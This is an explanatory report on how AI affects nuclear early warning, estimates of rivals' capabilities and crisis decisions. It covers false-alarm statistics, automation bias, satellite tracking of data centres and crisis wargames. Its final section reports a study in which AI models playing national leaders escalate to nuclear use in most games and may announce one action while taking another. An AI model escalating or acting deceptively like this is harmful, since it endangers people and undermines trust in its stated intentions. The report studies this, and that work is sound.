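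More advanced programs also learn which measurements usually occur together. Sixty vehicles might be normal when radio traffic is heavy, as in an exercise, but odd when the radios are silent. An alarm still only indicates that something is unusual, and people have to work out why.

The main gains are speed and breadth. Pierson writes in *Sensing the Threat* that sensors now produce more images in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year. She is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government. Automatic change detection lets analysts concentrate on the images that differ from earlier ones. In October 1962, it took at least 36 hours to alert senior American officials after a U-2 photographed Soviet forces in Cuba. CNA suggests that AI might have reduced that delay, although part of it came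 from moving and developing film, which digital cameras don't require.

Pierson's main example of learned baselines in regular use is China's monitoring of the South China Sea. According to the public reporting she cites, China combines satellite images, coastal sensors and the identification signals that ships broadcast. Its software learns normal ship movements and flags unusual loitering, changes in formation and new construction. Pierson wants the United States to adopt such systems faster, so she has a reason to stress Chinese progress. She also says American agencies still rely mainly on people to examine images.

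### What an alarm means

As in the search for launchers, even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99% of real preparations for attack and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days when no attack is coming. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence, gives:

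Chance of attack after an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of attack before the alarm, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In 10 million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms would therefore be real (99 of roughly 1,099).

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after the alarm |
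|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 9% |
| Crisis, with the same false-alarm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 99% |
| Crisis, with unusual activity causing more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The most worrying case is a crisis, when both sides cancel leave, move launchers and put more aircraft on alert, often as precautions. These actions depart from the peacetime baseline whether or not an attack is coming, so false alarms become more common. An officer who assumed that the peacetime false-alarm rate still held would report that an attack was nearly certain when the real chance was 50%. In Ellsberg's framework, a leader whose threshold for striking first had fallen to a 40% chance of enemy attack would have a reason to strike at 50%, but not at 9%.

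The result also depends on the chance of attack before the alarm, which leaders have to estimate themselves. If they put it at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the 50% in the last row falls to about 9%. They can also count the same evidence twice. If they have already raised their estimate because a rival's launchers are dispersing, an alarm triggered by the same dispersal should not raise it again.

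Watching more sites creates more opportunities for false alarms. If software checked 1,000 sites every day and the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 applied to each site, it would raise a false alarm about every ten days. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), when real targets are rare, an alarm becomes unreliable once the expected number of false alarms approaches the expected number of real detections, and nearly worthless once false alarms are expected to far outnumber real detections.

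### Why the false-alarm rate is hard to know

Testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a system raises false alarms on no more than 1 in 10,000 days. They can shorten this by using old records or testing many sites at once, but these methods add few days of nuclear crisis. If the records covered 30 crisis days without a false alarm, the true rate in a crisis could still be about 10%, a thousand times the peacetime figure.

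CNA considers it a central weakness of AI in nuclear operations that most of the training data come from peacetime competition. The same act can mean different things in peacetime and in war. A massive cyberattack in peacetime might suggest that a war is beginning. But in a war that has already killed thousands, a government that chose a cyberattack over more bombing might be trying to limit the fighting. Software trained only on peacetime data could misread that restraint as escalation.

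Data from other kinds of crisis are an imperfect substitute. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that a system trained on them would be more likely to miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear crisis, because each nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. Developers can also simulate attacks, but a simulation contains the preparations its designers expect, so a 99% detection rate in simulations shows how well the software recognises those preparations. A real attacker might prepare differently or try to deceive the sensors.

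AI could also change the baseline. CNA expects AI could help armed forces replace parts just before they fail, which would keep more weapons ready at any time. A rival's software, trained on the old maintenance schedule, might flag the higher readiness as preparation for war. It might also flag launchers that began following less regular, computer-planned routes. Both scenarios are inferences from how the technology works, and there is no public example of either causing a nuclear alarm.

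Pierson warns that image-recognition models trained on fixed data can quickly become obsolete and recommends continuous retraining. However, warning software that updates its baseline quickly may come to treat a slow military build-up as normal, while software that updates slowly will keep raising alarms about harmless changes. Analysts faced a similar choice when Soviet submarines began patrolling near the American coast, but those patrols developed over years, which gave people time to decide how to interpret them.

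### How people respond to an alarm

People often misjudge alarms even without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Many people, including doctors, put the figure much higher because they neglect the base rate.

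Their own experiment tested how AI affects this error. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then to choose again after receiving advice from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on balanced data, the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made participants worse at judging when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The balanced version helped them rely on the advice more appropriately over time.

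Warning software could have a similar imbalance, because its developers would have to add simulated attacks to records that contain no real ones. But the participants were ordinary internet users doing a medical task, and trained officers may respond differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had more accurate expectations of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggests that training can reduce the bias. It also warns that a standing order that puts too much trust in an algorithm could cause the same mistakes even if no individual officer were biased.

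These results are hard to reconcile with the older experiments that Horowitz cites, in which people with a reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to report. Training may explain the difference, but the stress of a real nuclear alarm would be hard to reproduce in any experiment. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects automation bias to be strongest when time is short and the evidence ambiguous. He is a retired American general who headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Human supervision has also failed with simpler systems. Messmer notes that human-operated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003.

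Many false alarms could also create what Horowitz calls a trust gap, leading officers to ignore a real attack. Even a correct output can mislead if it is worded loosely. In one of CNA's examples, a leader asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is likely. The software answers yes because it counts any chance above 50% as likely, but the leader understands the word to mean something much closer to certain.

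### How AI could improve warning

The case for AI is strongest where it helps people check an alarm. In the crisis example, one alarm left a 50% chance of attack. Suppose officers then consult a second system that also detects 99% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. If its errors are independent of the first system's, a second alarm raises the chance to 99%, and no alarm lowers it to 1%. A few minutes of checking could resolve most of the doubt. But the second alarm adds little if the same harmless activity triggers both systems.

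*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to make such checks. Software can compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. In 2024 the American arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Checks like these might have caught the Soviet false alarm in 1983 before it reached Petrov.

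Better warning could also mean fewer missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a missed attack may make a first strike more likely to succeed, so a system that misses fewer could make a surprise attack less tempting. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. To reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, operators need better data or better analysis, and AI could help with each.

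Earlier and faster warning could give leaders more time. If officers now need five minutes to assess a missile attack, leaders have 10 to 20 minutes left to decide. If software cut the assessment to one minute, they would have 14 to 24. Strategic warning could give them days, which they could use to contact the rival or move their own forces out of danger. Leaders could also use AI to question an alarm. CNA cites a proposal by the researcher Jaganath Sankaran for software that would give leaders who feared an imminent attack reasons to think no launch was happening.

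Agahi notes that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a genuine threat.

### What is known about American, Russian and Chinese systems

American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, but people interpret the results. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies for a more ambitious tool. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the tool would combine video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence into alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to a human analyst or feed an automated process.

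This was a request for proposals, so it shows what the Pentagon wants, not what it has. The confidence scores would also be hard to verify. A score of 90% should mean that nine out of ten alerts with that score are real, which engineers can test for missile launches but not for nuclear attacks.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. But he thought the use of AI in neighbouring systems was almost certain, and he warned that leaders might not know it had shaped the reports they received. The boundary between the two kinds of system is hard to draw because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

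Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continued on protecting nuclear networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon may be adopting AI faster in missile defence. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior American officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

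There is less public evidence on Russia, and it is older. In 2023 CNA reported that the Russian armed forces were developing AI and autonomous technology for early warning and missile defence, partly because they feared that American advances would threaten their ability to retaliate. CNA predicted that Russia would use AI to combine warning data from land, air, undersea and space sensors. Russian military writers insist on human control. It is unclear how far Perimetr, a Russian retaliation system, can operate automatically, and any claim that it uses machine learning would be speculation.

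China reveals even less. CNA found very little in authoritative Chinese sources about using AI in the country's own nuclear operations, though it thought China would probably consider a wide range of uses. The ship tracking that Pierson describes is evidence of learned baselines in conventional surveillance only. Gebara (2026) testified to the US Congress that China was shifting towards launch on warning. Such a shift would give China a strong reason to want faster and more reliable tactical warning, but it does not show that China has chosen AI to provide it.

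### Whether faster conventional war leaves less time to check

AI could shorten the days of crisis or conventional war before a launch, when leaders judge what the rival intends, but it does not shorten the half-hour flight of a long-range missile.

Conventional and nuclear forces often depend on the same equipment. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attack on an early-warning satellite might be meant to weaken missile defences in a conventional war, but the victim could read it as preparation for a nuclear strike. If one strike in 1,000 hit equipment that also serves nuclear forces, officials would have about ten days between such incidents at 100 strikes a day, but only about one day at 1,000 strikes a day.

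The second rate is realistic, since American forces exceeded it on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Newer tools are meant to be even faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one based on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. CNA worries that the United States, Russia and China will each adopt AI to decide faster than the others, leaving all three with less time to decide. In its example, a leader learns that one nuclear base is under attack, believes that AI-enabled weapons could disarm the country within minutes, and orders a nuclear response before finding out whether the attack extends further.

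During the Iran war, a targeting error led to a strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 that killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike when warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

But software does not always save as much time as its developers promise. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results in the American armed forces have fallen short of the hype. Leaders can also choose how to use any time they gain. Those who are confident they could retaliate can use it to check an alarm, while those who fear losing their missiles may use the same software to launch sooner.

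## Can states estimate rivals' capabilities when AI research leaves few outward signs?

Warning systems look for attacks by known weapons, but governments also have to work out what new weapons and methods a rival is developing. During the Cold War, they could learn a good deal by watching factories, test ranges and missile sites. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues asked whether this would still be possible once AI did much of the research. They interviewed former officials, laboratory directors and economists, and none was confident they could predict what would happen.

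They argue that AI may help a state uncover what its rival is hiding, but may also produce advances inside a data centre that the rival cannot see. Both could happen at once, so each state might lose old secrets while gaining new ones.

### Social and technological secrets

"Social secrets" are facts about people and organisations, such as what ministers said to each other about a war plan. They stay secret because of security measures and because human behaviour is hard to predict. Pruet and colleagues cite research that used statistical methods and AI to infer a remarkable amount about people's behaviour and decisions. They suggest that, in the extreme case, AI might roughly reconstruct a private meeting that nobody had bugged or leaked.

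"Technological secrets" are facts about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick of physics used in a weapon. Anyone clever enough can discover them independently. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It kept the invention private for years before researchers elsewhere came up with the idea themselves and published it. An AI system good enough at research could find a rival's technological secrets without spies or stolen blueprints.

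The rival might not see any of this work, because developing a new algorithm takes only computers, electricity and a few people. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told Pruet and colleagues that a developer could "own the economy of the world" if it "goes quiet" while turning AI into practical advances.

### Why a state that is behind might attack

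Pruet and colleagues describe three ways in which AI might improve as developers put more resources into it. If it improves gradually, a state that is behind has time to respond. If its abilities jump abruptly, a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. "Spiky" AI, which lies between the two, is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and ordinary in others.

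They then imagine two states. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or attack its rival's AI programme. If progress is gradual, the lagging state would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If progress is abrupt, it may expect its rival's future advantage to harm it more than a war now would. Strategists call such an attack preventive because it is meant to stop a danger from developing, whereas a pre-emptive strike answers an attack that seems imminent.

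A simplified calculation needs four quantities. Let q be the chance, in the lagging state's view, that the rival's project will succeed, and D the loss it would then suffer. Let s be the chance that an attack would stop the project, and A the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. Waiting costs q × D on average, and attacking costs A plus whatever danger remains, which is (1 − s) × q × D. Attacking therefore looks better only if:

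s × q × D > A

Suppose A is 30 and s is 80%. If progress is abrupt and D is 100, attacking looks better once q exceeds 37.5%. If progress is gradual and D is 20, attacking never looks better, because q × s × D is at most 16, which is less than A.

Secrecy can make an attack look more attractive or less. A state that cannot see its rival's research may fear the worst and set q high. But it may also not know which data centres to hit, or whether the rival keeps copies of the software elsewhere. If that lowers s to 30%, attacking looks no better than waiting, even if the project is certain to succeed.

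The threat of nuclear retaliation also deters an attack. If it raises A to 90, an attack with an 80% chance of success is no longer worthwhile at a D of 100. The dangerous exception is a project that the lagging state thinks will expose its nuclear forces, because waiting could leave it unable to retaliate. If that raises D to 150, attacking looks better than waiting once q exceeds 75%.

Pruet and colleagues support their version of this argument with game theory and cite no case of one state attacking another's AI programme.

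### How Laird uses the argument

In his essay on "chaos management", Laird treats many of these open questions as findings. For example, Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will "enable significant scientific discovery in a datacenter with minimal observability". Laird presents this as a point they emphasise, and describes a world in which governments' main ways of understanding their strategic environment "have become unreliable". He sometimes hedges with "may" and "if", but concludes that "the choice has already been made" between crisis management and chaos management.

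He also leaves out part of the argument. In the same table, Pruet and colleagues list the "emergence of entirely new" indicators as a possible result, alongside the erosion of traditional ones. They present both a gradual case and an abrupt one without choosing between them. They also note that AI models' abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, which is some evidence against very uneven progress.

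Pruet and colleagues use "false stability" for a calm that comes from inaction. Governments don't know whether AI will upset their defences, so expensive precautions seem premature, and nothing appears to change. Laird explained the phrase the same way in an article on 16 February 2026, but in an essay published the next day he tied it to sudden jumps in capability.

Governments can reduce inaction under uncertainty by measuring what AI can do and preparing earlier. Measurement will help less with unpredictable jumps in capability, so for those they need forces that can survive a surprise. The two problems can also occur together, and then a government that has put off its precautions will suffer more from a jump.

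### Sailors on a fitness app

Outsiders can sometimes infer military routines, a kind of social secret, from public data. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber security official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

French submariners revealed such a pattern even without AI analysis. In January 2025 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that crew members at Île Longue, the base of France's ballistic-missile submarines, had recorded their runs on the fitness app Strava and left the records public. When several stopped running at about the same time and resumed weeks later, the gap suggested the dates of a patrol.

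One sailor's gap is weak evidence because he may have been injured or on leave, but several gaps that start in the same week are much stronger evidence. If each sailor has a 5% chance of starting a long break in any given week for ordinary reasons, the chance that three given sailors all do so in the same week is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). This assumes that their reasons are independent, which would not be true at Christmas, when many sailors take leave at the same time.

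Journalists could find this pattern without AI, by reading profiles and comparing dates. AI could do the same work for thousands of people at many bases, match accounts under different names, and combine the runs with photographs or family posts. That would make similar leaks easier to find and more useful together.

The records revealed roughly when a submarine was away, but not where it was. The timing is still useful to an enemy that wants to follow a submarine from port. But a navy can easily fix the leak by banning the app, or even exploit it by having someone on shore keep running with a sailor's watch.

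Reconstructing a cabinet meeting is much harder than guessing patrol dates. A navy repeats its patrols for decades, so anyone can keep checking guesses against later patrols. But governments seldom debate nuclear war and rarely release the minutes soon afterwards, so developers have few examples for training or testing software.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

There is much better evidence that AI can uncover technological secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there for anyone to find.

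Ten months earlier, Pruet and colleagues had listed advances in code-breaking among the discoveries that could upset deterrence. They worried that a state able to break its rival's codes might forge messages, which could lead to misperception and escalation.

The public learned about the weaknesses in stages, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, set out:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
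|---|---|
| Late November | Rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers; independent cryptographers called it impractical |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
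| 2 December | The NSA and two other government bodies stated that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use |

The case supports the claim about unseen discoveries. The two companies made their discoveries in "recent months", and outsiders had no satellite image or test flight to infer them from. The rumours were about a different problem. The companies are still withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the discoveries stayed hidden.

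It also shows how hard it is to judge a partly disclosed capability. Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods, was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. British officials confirmed a new discovery but saw no immediate threat. Russian or Chinese officials who read these statements would have learned that the Americans had found something, but not whether it could expose their own messages.

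On the other hand, two companies independently found weaknesses within a short time. If that is typical, an unseen lead in mathematics may not last long, because a rival with similar models can make the same discovery. The companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The case became public because the discoverers reported it to their government, which wanted people to upgrade. But a military laboratory that found a weakness in a rival's codes would have a strong reason to keep it secret, so the known cases probably understate how much goes unseen.

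A mathematical weakness in encryption also takes time to exploit, because a spy agency has to turn it into a practical attack and obtain the encrypted traffic before it can read any messages. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. That threatens secrets that stay sensitive for years, such as the design of a warhead, more than a submarine's orders for the next day.

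The defender needs time as well. The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum method for breaking common codes in 1994, but the American standards agency, NIST, did not announce its competition for resistant ones until 2016. The 2026 discoveries did not affect the resulting standards. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the danger, so they planned to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. A state whose rival had kept the discovery secret might have continued at the old pace.

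### Estimating computing power from above

The data centres that produce AI discoveries are large, hot and hard to hide, even though the discoveries themselves may be invisible. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, used satellite images to study one of the largest AI data centres in China. They expressed the result in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the output of one Nvidia H100 chip.

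| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the buildings likely to hold AI chips | Dense cooling equipment in two of the three zones | 4 buildings |
| Estimate how much power their computers can use | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Check which buildings are running | Vapour above a cooling tower; coloured "ghosts" showing that fans were turning | 3 of the 4 |
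| Estimate the number of chips | Opening dates and Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months from sale to use | About 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B |
| Convert to a common unit | One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000) |

The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, but even the top estimate gives Horinger far less computing power than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the range runs from about 3% to 12% if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

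Analysts can estimate a data center's future capacity by watching its construction, which limits uncertainty much as satellite images of missile complexes did in the 1960s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It also mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, which would make the forecast much less certain.

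National totals are harder to estimate. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, write that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. These totals cover data centres of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to AI capacity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, several groups were also using satellite images to track data centres before anyone had published a basic assessment of what such images can and cannot show.

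Cooling towers also do not reveal whether a building's chips are being used to answer chatbot questions, train a new model or design a sonar. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

### From computing power to capability

An analyst who knows how many chips a rival has still needs to estimate what the resulting AI can do, and such estimates may be unreliable. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

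So an analyst who trusted the public estimates would have overestimated the computing a frontier model needed, and might have dismissed a rival with fewer chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 81,000 H100-equivalents would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days. At Horinger's present efficiency, the smaller cluster's computers would use about 21 megawatts, less than a thousandth of China's estimated data-centre capacity. Satellites could photograph the building, but analysts would have little reason to single it out.

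This calculation makes secret training look easier than it is. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and they need the right methods as well as the chips. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish stressed that computing power is still important to AI research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure also applies to most, not all, of the year's models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous, and another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

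Better measurements of training would not fully solve the problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further by trial and error, a stage called reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic tested some models under different conditions, so small differences may not mean much. But a state that obtained only the loss figures could have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

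The difficulty of estimating capabilities also makes it hard to tell gradual from abrupt progress. The research organisation METR estimated that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of their prediction error, had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measures of the models' capabilities showed no equivalent acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

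Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but the company may keep its strongest models internal. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic introduces its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by acknowledging that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It plans to let independent evaluators in, but these would presumably not include rival governments.

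### From a discovery to a weapon

A discovery made inside a data centre needs further work before it becomes a military capability. Suppose an AI system designs a much better magnetic sensor for finding submarines. A navy would still have to test and manufacture it, fit it to thousands of drones and train crews. Much of this would be visible to satellites or known to suppliers and their employees. A rival might miss the discovery but still have years of warning before the navy could use it against a whole submarine fleet.

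Organisations also adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they integrate it. He compared a force that cannot integrate it to someone with a feast in front of them and their jaw wired shut.

Laird's claim that the first sign of a breakthrough may be its use in the field is therefore stronger for software than for new hardware, because armed forces can install software on equipment they already have. A new program could raise the detection range of existing hydrophones, or recognise launchers in images from satellites already in orbit, with no change that a rival could photograph. A code-breaking method needs even less new equipment.

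Even when AI research leaves few outward signs, a government can count its rival's hydrophones and satellites and estimate the limits of what better software could do with them. Software can't make an image of a cloud-covered road from an optical satellite that recorded only cloud. Improvements within those limits are harder to estimate because they can be large and sudden. A government that knows exactly how many sensors its rival has may still not know whether they can detect a submarine at one kilometre or two.

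## Does AI make leaders' decisions in a crisis harder to predict?

A government that has estimated its rival's forces still has to judge what the rival's leaders will do with them. AI could make this harder if leaders behave differently because they think the other side is using AI, or if they take advice from AI models that behave in unfamiliar ways. AI could also make it easier by helping governments forecast each other's moves. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but mostly through games, surveys and forecasting contests, because there is no public record of a nuclear crisis in which AI advice was decisive.

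### When a rival's AI is unknown

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, describes in *Algorithmic Stability* two crisis games it ran in early 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Only the intelligence about Purple's AI differed. One group knew how advanced it was, and the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions. The players did not know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves, which became more violent in each of the three rounds whatever Green did.

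In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the type or forcefulness of their responses. In the later rounds, the groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS concluded that AI will assist strategy without fundamentally changing it.

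Twenty-nine people is a small sample for that conclusion. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test could easily miss even a large difference. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other truly favoured a certain response, the test would miss the difference more often than not.

The groups did differ in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI mostly answered with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose significantly heavier conventional attacks, and some of them argued for "escalating to de-escalate". There were signs of this in the first round, when 60% of the uninformed group's responses were of medium force, compared with 36% of the informed group's. CSIS thinks the uninformed players were probing to find out what Purple could do.

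This result supports the idea that bounded uncertainty restrains people in a crisis, but it is the only significant one among at least six comparisons. Even if the information about AI had made no difference, six independent tests would have had about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

CSIS also asked players which part of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards its decision systems, hoping to slow the crisis down, while the others leaned towards its weapons, but the difference was not significant. In the discussions, some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival could trigger an automated retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand (Perimetr).

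Every group faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the effect of the AI itself. They therefore cannot support CSIS's broader statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own". CSIS recommends repeating the experiment with more players, including more from outside the United States, and with different levels of AI.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

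A government might also use AI to change what its rival expects. Strategists often compare a nuclear confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether giving a computer control of a nuclear launch has a similar effect. A leader who has threatened nuclear war may back out because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal, whereas a computer would follow its program.

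The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, people controlled the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The table shows how automation changed the answers.

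| | 800 British adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

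For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, and they still found an effect on credibility. Because the survey included so few members of Parliament, each of them read both versions, in random order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

The politicians thought Russia equally likely to launch in both versions, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with it. In a calculation like Ellsberg's, only the 39% would matter, so this explanation works only if the politicians disliked the uncertainty itself. Alternatively, they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would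 give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

An automated system that worked perfectly and that everyone believed in would make a state more predictable, because its rivals would know exactly what would trigger a launch. But rivals would have trouble confirming that the system existed. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, whereas in a real crisis, Schwartz and Horowitz point out, Russia would be very unlikely to share the program's source code and would have a reason to bluff. They also think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, given the danger of malfunctions and hacking.

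### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI models behave when they play the leaders themselves. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. The side whose action had the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and it won outright if its lead reached five points. Each nuclear move also had a 5%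 to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more extreme.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The 95% may be somewhat too high because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards on the scale, and two of those six options are threats to destroy cities, which a model could make without firing anything.

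| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
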